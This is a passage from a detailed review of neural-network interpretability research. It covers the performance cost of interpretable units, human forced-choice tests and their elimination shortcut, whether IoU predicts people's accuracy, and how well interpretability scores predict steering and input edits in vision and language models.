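Finally, a description can be correct even if the unit is dispensable. "Responds to wheels" is true or false depending on when the unit is active. Under the broad definition of a unit that Oikarinen and colleagues use, it can be true even if later layers don't use what it describes. But a correct description of a unit that later layers don't use explains nothing about the network's output, so anyone who defends descriptions this way gives up the claim that Leavitt and Morcos were attacking.

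### What does it cost to train for interpretable units?

Researchers can also train networks to have interpretable units, but they disagree about whether this reduces performance. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes suppressing monosemantic neurons, those with a single meaning, to improve performance, partly because switching off a neuron for "French" harmed a small language model more than a large one. Greater redundancy in the large model could also explain that result. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a later study, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024), found that monosemanticity and a model's capacity increase together, but it calls the question unsettled.

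Specialised neurons may help a network learn from fewer examples. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct answer. With the standard activation function, about 16% of the active neurons specialised in one cluster's features, although the network was not given cluster labels. About two thirds of these neurons got most of their activation from that cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, as the number of clusters grows, such networks can learn from far fewer examples than methods that use one simple representation for all the data. But the proof compares different kinds of learner, so it does not show that the same network would do worse if its neurons could not specialise.

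For language models, a common approach is to enforce sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Another language model described 100 of the neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, 67% for those in an ordinary model of the same width, and 50% by chance. However, the sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with equal performance, which had 1,024. *TopK Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models with sparse activity perform well with a moderate increase in size.

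In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead forced most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Their models, trained on Python code, needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models to do simple tasks equally well. For example, to close a string with the right quotation mark, one model uses a neuron that detects opening quotation marks and another that tells single from double ones. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. Keeping only this circuit preserved performance on the task, and deleting it severely damaged performance, so the model needs these units, which match simple concepts.

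These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Some of their units still have several meanings. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers still struggle to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Training on concept labels reduces performance less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, each represented as a direction. It scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the models also differ in amount of training, this gap does not isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues tested that more directly by comparing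 models with and without the layer, and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale.

How much accuracy an image classifier loses by relying on labelled concept units depends on the task. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) examines models that combine these units with unlabelled ones. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, training a model to rely less on its unlabelled units lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. When the task was to add handwritten digits, models with a simple linear last step could be accurate or interpretable but not both, even though the labelled concepts contained all the necessary information. But in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), training on concept labels as well as the task consistently improved accuracy.

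*DUNE* (2026) avoids the trade-off by leaving training unchanged. It splits each unit of a trained network into several subunits, one per concept, whose activations add up to the original unit's activation. The network's output, and therefore its accuracy, stays exactly the same.

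## Can people predict what a well-aligned unit will do?

People may be able to learn what a unit responds to and predict its activity on new images, even if the network doesn't need that unit. Researchers have tested this since 2020 with methods from experimental psychology. People who have seen good example images usually do much better than chance, but part of their success comes from a shortcut. None of the studies compares people's predictions with the units' IoU.

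### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies use. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and must pick the one that strongly activates the channel. Guessing would be right half the time.

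The example images were either photographs or synthetic images optimised to produce extreme activations. Across 45 channels, ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without examples, they were close to chance. Channels that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, from 73% after one strongly activating photograph to 91% after nine photographs from each extreme.

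Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, so they made the choice easy. Out of 50,000 photographs, the weakly activating one was always among the bottom 20, and the strongly activating one ranked between 91st and 110th.

The test also differs from IoU in two ways. Participants never see a label, so a channel can do well even if Broden has no name for its pattern. The researchers also average the channel's activation over the whole map, so it does not matter where in the image the channel is active.

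### From one network to 835

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports results from the same test for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people per unit. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), although the largest had 13 times as many parameters.

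For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test harder by having people choose between less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the strongly activating photograph came from around the top 1% of activations. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. The units that people found easy in the original test did not reliably stay easy.

This matters for IoU because its threshold is low enough to include many less extreme activations. In the last layer of VGG-16, a unit's active positions can cover about 3,300 objects the size of the parked car. If each is in a different image, 5.5% of the collection contains some activity. The comparison is rough because the forced-choice test ranks images by their average activation, while IoU uses single positions. Still, people who can recognise a unit's 100 strongest images may not be able to predict the activity that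 determines its IoU.

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. (Klindt and colleagues had tried this a year earlier with a different similarity measure.) Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of examples E. A plus sign marks strongly activating images and a minus sign marks weakly activating ones. The model computes

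evidence = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and turns it into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

Across individual units, these scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results. The researchers estimate that noise in the human results limits the correlation to about 0.82. They also used the scores to pick 42 units they expected to be easy and 42 they expected to be hard in each of two networks, then tested 236 new people. As predicted, people did better on the easy units than on random ones, and worse on the hard units.

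Because they didn't have to pay participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Most of the variation between networks came from their lowest-scoring units. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depend on colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as the network became more accurate. Class selectivity in ResNet-50 also rises sharply in the first epoch, but it is unclear whether the two changes are connected.

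All of these tests used single units. In their 2024 study, Colin and colleagues asked 481 people to do the forced-choice test with either neurons or learned features from ResNet50 and VGG16. They found the features by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations A as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

The columns of D are the learned directions, and Z gives the strength of each direction in each image. Neither D nor Z can contain negative numbers, so directions can add to one another but not cancel out.

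People consistently found the learned features easier to interpret than the neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 only when people saw learned features. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, whose learned directions are spread over more neurons. But in an exploratory test with the automated score, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a layer's units and features from sparse autoencoders. The advantage of learned features may depend on how researchers find them, or the automated score may not capture it.

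### Right answers by elimination

If all the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can infer that the other photograph is the right answer without knowing what activates the unit. Three participants in the original experiments told Borowski and colleagues that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do with this shortcut. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which give people almost no information about what activates the unit. If the test measured only whether people understood what activates a unit, they would be right half the time after this change.

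| Network | Original test | Uninformative images | Difference | Difference ÷ room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points | 0.569 |

People did significantly better than chance for both networks. The shortcut also helped more with ResNet-50, so the two networks' original scores are not comparable. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baseline from each score and conclude that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50, reversing the original ranking.

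That conclusion depends on how one corrects for the shortcut. Someone who can already find the answer by elimination gains nothing from also recognising the unit's pattern, so understanding the unit should add fewer points when the baseline is 60% than when it is 53.6%. Subtraction doesn't account for this. The last column therefore shows the difference divided by the room for improvement above the baseline, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. By this measure, the two networks are tied. The baselines are also uncertain by about two points each.

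The control thus supports the conclusion that the original ranking was unreliable more strongly than it supports the opposite ranking. A three-point gap was weak evidence from the start. When planning their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues considered a difference of ten points large enough to matter in practice.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a correction by subtraction for explanations in general:

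explanation utility = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

In the forced-choice test, the measured benefit of an explanation depends on the baseline. People who saw no examples scored close to 50%, while people who saw only informative weak examples scored 60% for ResNet-50. Elimination counts as part of what people learned from the explanation only if the 50% baseline is used.

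The automated score has the same weakness. Two of the four terms in its formula compare the new photographs with the weak examples. A unit can therefore get a high score because its weak examples resemble one another, even if its strong examples have nothing in common. The close match with human results does not rule this out, because people can also rely on similarities among the weak examples.

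Elimination is sometimes justified, because Borowski and colleagues measured each channel before the step that turns negative values into zero. If corn makes the value strongly negative, the channel does respond to corn, and knowing this helps people predict the value. But the next layer receives a zero for corn, as it does for every other image with a negative value. People who recognise corn therefore learn little about what the channel passes on when it is active.

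### Where does a feature fire, and what does it show?

In their main experiments, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two new tests. They studied six vision transformers and used sparse autoencoders to find features in one late layer of each. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. All except ViT-S were similar in size.

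The researchers used the same 559 photographs for every network so that they could compare features with similar roles. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification of it. This gave about 5,900 different features across the six networks.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active in those photographs. In the "where" test, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the "what" test, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

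The score for a click depends on the new photograph's heatmap, which participants did not see. Let p be the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and m the share with values no higher than the heatmap's average. Then

score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose someone clicks on a pixel at the 80th percentile. If the activity is spread out and averages at the 60th percentile, the click scores 0.75. If the activity is concentrated in a small spot and averages at the 90th percentile, the same click scores 0.44 because it missed the spot.

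A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, is what someone would get by clicking on a pixel with average activity. Clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.45 for the spread-out feature and 0.30 for the concentrated one. But people do not click evenly. Someone who knows nothing about a feature may well click on the main object, and this could raise their score because features that matter for classifying a photograph are probably often active there. Asking people to click without seeing any examples would measure this advantage, as the uninformative images did for the forced-choice test.

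The "what" test has two scores. For plausibility, a version of CLIP measures how well a description fits crops around the most active points in the example photographs. Descriptions paired with images of the wrong feature average 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives the results for each network, with medians for the three interpretability scores:

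| Network | "Where" score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher on all three interpretability measures than the four networks trained without class labels. People's confidence did not reliably match these scores. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which scored lowest for location and agreement.

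The two networks trained on labels may lead partly because of how the researchers chose features. They selected the features that mattered most for ImageNet's object classes, and training a network to tell labelled classes apart can be expected to produce features that follow object categories. The ranking also changed when the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method. ViT-B stayed first, but DINOv3 and CLIP moved ahead of ViT-S.

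### Is a local feature easier to predict?

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that distinguish the more interpretable networks. One was locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. For a heatmap with n pixel values x, they calculate

locality = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

The result is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 1 if only a single pixel is active. They averaged it over each network's features and compared the six averages with the interpretability scores. They did the same for several other properties, with these rank correlations:

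| Property of the network | "Where" score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with people's broad similarity judgments | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Overlap with image regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

A broad similarity judgment is, for example, whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. How closely a network matched people's finer judgments, such as those about two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability.

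Locality plausibly helps people. A feature that is active only on a dog's ear gives them one thing to look at, while a feature active over half the picture leaves them to work out what the active areas have in common. The researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality and to score the clicks, so heatmap errors could affect both. Those errors cannot be the whole explanation, because locality also correlates with the agreement score, which compares only the words people wrote. However, if concentrated features tend to lie on the main object, people could do well on them in the "where" test just by clicking on that object.

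With only six networks, a correlation must be very strong to be statistically significant, so these results do not show that task performance and interpretability are unrelated. All the correlations of interpretability with ImageNet accuracy and with outlining objects are negative. Those with ImageNet accuracy are also close to what Zimmermann and colleagues found with the automated score for 835 networks. A moderate negative relationship would fit both studies better than Colin and colleagues' conclusion that task performance and interpretability are largely independent.

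It is also unclear whether locality predicts which units *within* a network are easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023 using the local contrast in each unit's activation maps, which should be high when activity is concentrated in one place. The correlation between local contrast and people's accuracy ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across networks. How rarely a unit was active did not predict accuracy either.

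The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The network averages of two measures can rise together even if the measures are not correlated among the units of any one network, and people taking the forced-choice test do not have to say where a unit is active. Researchers could help settle the question by using the scores for the 5,900 features to calculate the correlation within each network.

### Are units with a high IoU easier to predict?

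Colin and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for conflating concept alignment with interpretability, and write that the two "do not necessarily coincide". They support this with the comparisons of attended regions and similarity judgments. But those comparisons describe whole networks and don't measure whether a feature matches a labelled concept. One of the properties compared, the match with broad similarity judgments, was even positively associated with interpretability.

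GoogLeNet is a better example of a mismatch. Zhou and colleagues rank it fourth out of five networks by number of unique detectors, while Zimmermann and colleagues rank it first out of 835 by their automated score. The detector count covers one layer, whereas the automated score averages over many, so some disagreement is to be expected. The comparison also doesn't show whether units with higher IoU *within* GoogLeNet are easier to predict.

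None of these studies reports the correlation between IoU and people's accuracy across individual units. In the Network Dissection rater check, people made no predictions; they judged whether labels fitted images they could already see. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares human perception with computed measures, including one of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, but it calculates these measures from the example images without using concept masks.

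Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, show why it is risky to assume such a correlation exists. They compared common measures for sparse autoencoder features in vision models, such as sparsity and how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activity, with an automated interpretability score that they validated in a user study. The score adapts OpenAI's method for GPT-2 XL to images, using captions of small image patches in place of text. The common measures, which did not include IoU, correlated neither with this score nor with one another.

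The bus detectors that Gale and colleagues studied allow a rough estimate for IoU. Suppose a person knows only the label "bus" and has to choose between a strongly activating photograph and a weakly activating one. If exactly one of them shows a bus, the person picks it, and otherwise guesses. Let h be the share of strongly activating photographs that show a bus, and f the share of weakly activating ones that do. The expected accuracy is then

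accuracy = 0.5 + (h − f)/2

Here h is the share of buses among a unit's top 100 photographs, and f is close to zero because buses are rare in ImageNet. The best VGG-16 unit has 53 buses in its top 100, which gives an accuracy of about 76%. The two units at the 0.04 cut-off give 54% and 56%. But in the scene-trained GoogLeNet, the four units with the same IoU of 0.11 would give accuracies ranging from 51% to 70%.

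Real people would probably do somewhat better, because someone who reads "bus" might also choose a street over a beach. But the estimate suggests that a label near the cut-off helps very little, and that IoU predicts a label's usefulness much better in some networks than in others.

A first real test would take little work, because the human scores that Zimmermann and colleagues collected in 2023 are public and seven of their nine networks are convolutional. Researchers could run Network Dissection on the roughly 590 units tested in those seven networks and correlate each unit's highest IoU with people's accuracy on that unit. With that many units, they would have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.12. But the human scores include answers people found by elimination, and they measure what people learn from example images, not from labels.

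A better experiment would use units with a wide range of IoU values, for concepts that cover similar shares of the images. Some participants would see only the unit's label, some only example images, and some neither. All participants would then predict the unit's response to new photographs and click where they expected it to be active. The photographs should include some that activate the unit moderately, some that show the concept but leave the unit inactive, and some that activate the unit without showing the concept.

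If only the people given labels did better on units with a higher IoU, IoU would measure how good the label is, and a low score could mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word. If people given example images also did better on those units, the units themselves would be easier to understand, as the word "interpretability" in the original paper suggests.

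## Do interpretability scores predict success in explaining or changing outputs?

Few studies have checked whether a better interpretability score makes a network's output easier to explain or change. So far the link looks weak, partly because what activates a unit can be quite different from the unit's effect on the output. Someone who can predict when a unit will be active may therefore still be unable to explain or change the output.

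### Is a network more accurate when a well-matched unit is active?

Mu and Andreas tested IoU most directly. For each unit, they measured how accurately the whole model classified the inputs that activated that unit, then correlated this accuracy with the unit's IoU. They did this for two models. One was the scene-trained ResNet-18 whose units they described with logical formulas. The other does natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For that model, the concepts were common words, parts of speech, and how many words the two sentences share.

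| Model | Longest formula | Correlation between IoU and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 10 concepts | 0.31 |
| Language inference | 3 concepts | −0.60 |

The signs are opposite because of the concepts available. Broden's labels for scenes include beds, water and staircases, which are useful for recognising a bedroom or a swimming hole. But no rule about individual words can settle whether one sentence follows from another, so a language neuron that closely fits such a rule is probably using a shortcut. One neuron is active mainly when "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and it pushes the model towards "contradiction". That would be a mistake for the premise "A man is cooking" and the hypothesis "A person is making food". A unit with a high IoU can therefore make the model less accurate.

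The correlations are hard to interpret causally, because accuracy can be high on inputs that activate a unit without the unit contributing to it. Suppose a unit responds to pool tables, and game rooms are easy for the network to recognise. Accuracy will be high whenever the unit is active, even if the unit has no effect on the network's output. Comparing images of the same class that do and don't activate the unit would remove this problem.

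In the language model, any activation above zero counts, so IoU also depends on how often a neuron is active. One neuron has an IoU of 0.586, although Mu and Andreas call its meaning unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes a few words such as "nobody", so it must cover nearly every pair of sentences, which makes its IoU close to the share of pairs that activate the neuron. If a neuron is active on most inputs, the model's accuracy on those inputs must also be close to its overall accuracy. This could strengthen or weaken the correlation for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

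### Changing an answer by editing the input

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to make the models fail. The units they studied feed directly into the output, so a single weight shows how strongly each unit supports each class. They looked for questionable links between a unit's formula and a class it supports, then edited an input to exploit such a link.

One unit that supports "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed several networks' classification to "grotto". Another unit supports "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the ResNet-18 classify it as a clean room. This edit worked with the igloo at a range of sizes and positions, but an edit meant to change the classification of a street to "fire escape" was less reliable.

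For the language model, they changed the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The premise was about three women preparing a meal, so the correct label changed from "implied" to "neither". The model predicted "contradiction", as expected from the description of a neuron for "nobody".

These edits show that a unit's description can lead to a correct prediction about the output. But Mu and Andreas chose the examples and don't report how often such edits fail. The blue water edit also worked on networks whose units they had not examined, so it probably exploits a pattern in the training photographs that someone could have guessed without looking at any unit. The igloo edit did not work on the other networks, which makes it better evidence that the unit's description was useful.

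Neither kind of example shows that a higher IoU helps. To show that, researchers would have to make edits for units with high and low IoU and compare how often the answer changes as predicted. They would also need control edits that paste in unrelated objects of the same size.

### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

A common test of usefulness in language models is steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activity to change what it writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each one two scores.

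For the interpretability score, a language model described 1,000 of the autoencoder's features and predicted which new passages would activate them. For the steering score, the researchers steered the model with 100 features while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model then gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the feature's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

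Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of autoencoders, they checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score:

τ = (pairs ranked alike − pairs ranked oppositely) / all pairs

Kendall's τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked in the same order by interpretability and by steering is (1 + τ)/2, or about 65%, with an interval of 58% to 71%. Someone who always picked the more interpretable of two autoencoders would therefore get the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

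The link was strongest for autoencoders that use few features at a time:

| Active features per token (approx.) | τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row compares only 15 autoencoders, and only the first row's value differs significantly from zero. The average of the six values is 0.17, and its interval includes zero. Part of the overall link may therefore come from sparsity, if sparser autoencoders tend to be easier to describe and better for steering.

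These scores are averages for whole autoencoders, so even a strong link between them would not show that the better-described features *within* one autoencoder are better for steering. This matters because steering a model requires choosing a feature. The interpretability score also tests a description written by a language model, so the result may not carry over to IoU.

The score may not measure the descriptions very accurately either. Using stored data from a similar test, Chen trained a small model to make the predictions without the descriptions, and it still scored 83% as high as when trained with them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices in the scoring procedure affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure for all 90 autoencoders, so their comparison is fair in that respect, but another procedure might rank them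 differently. If the score is noisy, the true link with steering could be stronger than 0.298.

### What happens after selecting better features?

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they affect the model's confidence in its next token. They amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

where the sum is over the k most likely tokens. The features with the largest change in either direction became candidates for steering. This criterion uses no information about what activates a feature or what it means, but it more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. In Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, the score rose from 0.171 to 0.399. Some of the increase may come from the procedure, which tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the best.

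After this selection, the link with interpretability seemed to disappear (tau = −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features and may be harmful.

That conclusion goes too far, because the second correlation uses each autoencoder's *percentage gain* from selection, not its final steering score. An autoencoder that already steers well can gain less in percentage terms and still be better afterwards, as in this invented example:

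| Autoencoder | Steering score before | Steering score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More interpretable | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Less interpretable | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |

The more interpretable autoencoder is better both before and after selection, but its gain is smaller. A value near zero therefore shows only that interpretability does not predict how much selection helps. The interpretability scores also covered a broad sample of features, not just the selected ones. Correlating the selected features' interpretability scores with their steering scores would test the conclusion more directly.

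### What activates a feature and what it does

One reason for a weak link is that most descriptions cover what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Someone who saw only the activating sentences would call it a business feature, but someone who also saw which words it makes more likely could work out that it helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

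They compared the usual descriptions, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate a feature most, with two kinds based on the model's output. For the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activations into token scores, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For the second, they amplified the feature and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. A language model then wrote a description from each list.

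Each description was then tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one from the model steered with the feature and two from the model steered with random features, and picked the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

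Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on output usually did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma-2 features, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55 to 57% for the two output-based kinds. Combining the kinds of description generally improved results on both tests. An automated interpretability score resembles the input test, so it favors descriptions that are less informative about steering.

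Input-based and output-based descriptions of a feature are often related, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two for 100 features and judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, one description was a more general version of the other, in another 23% the two complemented each other, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs may be more common among features in general.

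Output-based descriptions also helped to find inputs for "dead" features, which no text in the original collection had activated. Prompts based on what these features promote activated 62% of the dead features in one part of Gemma-2 and 9% in another. The 62% rate suggests that what a feature promotes is related to what activates it.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token on the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

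| Favoured token | Input score | Output score | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | No useful effect; at high strength, the model repeats "school" |
| "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | A coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair |

The "primary" feature seems to represent that the word has just appeared. Amplifying it makes the model continue as if "primary" had just appeared, which explains the repeated "school". In two Gemma-2 models, few features had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores typically occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

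Features useful for steering may still be easy to describe, because the input score is low whenever the activating tokens differ from the promoted ones. A feature that is active on "she brushed her long" and promotes "hair" could have an input score of zero but do well on an automated interpretability score, since a description of when it is active might be very accurate.

Selecting features by output score improved steering on AxBench, the benchmark whose ratings Wang and colleagues also used. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores published with AxBench. In their own runs, the improvement was smaller. Selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times). Simply asking the model to include the concept gives a score of about 1.07.

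Wang and colleagues found that their own criterion works even better than the output score, by 53% on average. The advantages calculated from the mean scores in their paper are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models, so they probably averaged the percentages over individual autoencoders.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues that found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based score. Arad and colleagues describe that correlation as weak.

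### Do good descriptions identify neurons that matter?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and built sentences to expose mistakes in the descriptions. Of the sentences that fit the description, 64% activated the neuron, and of the sentences that activated it, 50% fit the description. The average F1 was 0.56.

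Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, which shows that even a very high score is not reliable evidence of a good description. All of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker over such a narrow range, so the score could still help separate good descriptions from bad ones over a wider range.

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They replaced the value of a neuron with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They used similar tests for numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, replacing the values of many neurons at once and choosing the neurons in three ways:

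- at random
- by the score of a description that mentions the concept
- by how closely the neuron's activity followed the relevant words in the test sentences

Neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the output about as often as random neurons did, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activity did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect that the whole layer could produce.

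The problem therefore seems to be mainly the descriptions or their scores, not the idea of matching activity to a concept, because a direct measure of the match did predict which neurons mattered as a group. However, that measure had the advantage of using words from the test sentences themselves, and it still selected hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer.

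### Tests on single features

More recent studies compare scores with effects for individual features. Of these, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the measure closest to IoU. It labels features of Gemma-2 without using a language model to describe them. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They counted a feature as active on a post if it was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens, then calculated F1 between the feature's activity and each tag.

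Ordinary F1 tends to be higher for common tags, so the adjusted F1 shows what the score would be if every tag appeared in one post in a thousand. Suppose a tag appears on 100 of 10,000 posts, and a feature is active on 80 of those and on 20 others. Its ordinary F1 is 0.80. At one post in a thousand, there would be about ten times as many false alarms per correct detection, so the adjusted F1 is 0.42.

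Jørgensen and Hansen removed features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. On AxBench, steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights, but not as well as prompting. Features chosen only by how well they matched the tags also tended to produce the tagged topic.

This is encouraging for concept alignment scores, but it concerns only the best matches among thousands of features. Those features could steer well even if scores and steering were only weakly correlated overall. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that autoencoders with many active features could steer well, which conflicts with the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that interpretability is useful mainly when few features are active. The better labels may explain the difference.

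*From Correlation to Cause* found that, among 15 name-selective features in GPT-2, the more selective a feature was for its name, the less removing it affected the model's preference for that name. The correlation was −0.56, but with only 15 features, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly −0.83 to −0.07. All 15 were chosen because they responded strongly to one name, so the result doesn't show how they compare with unselective features.

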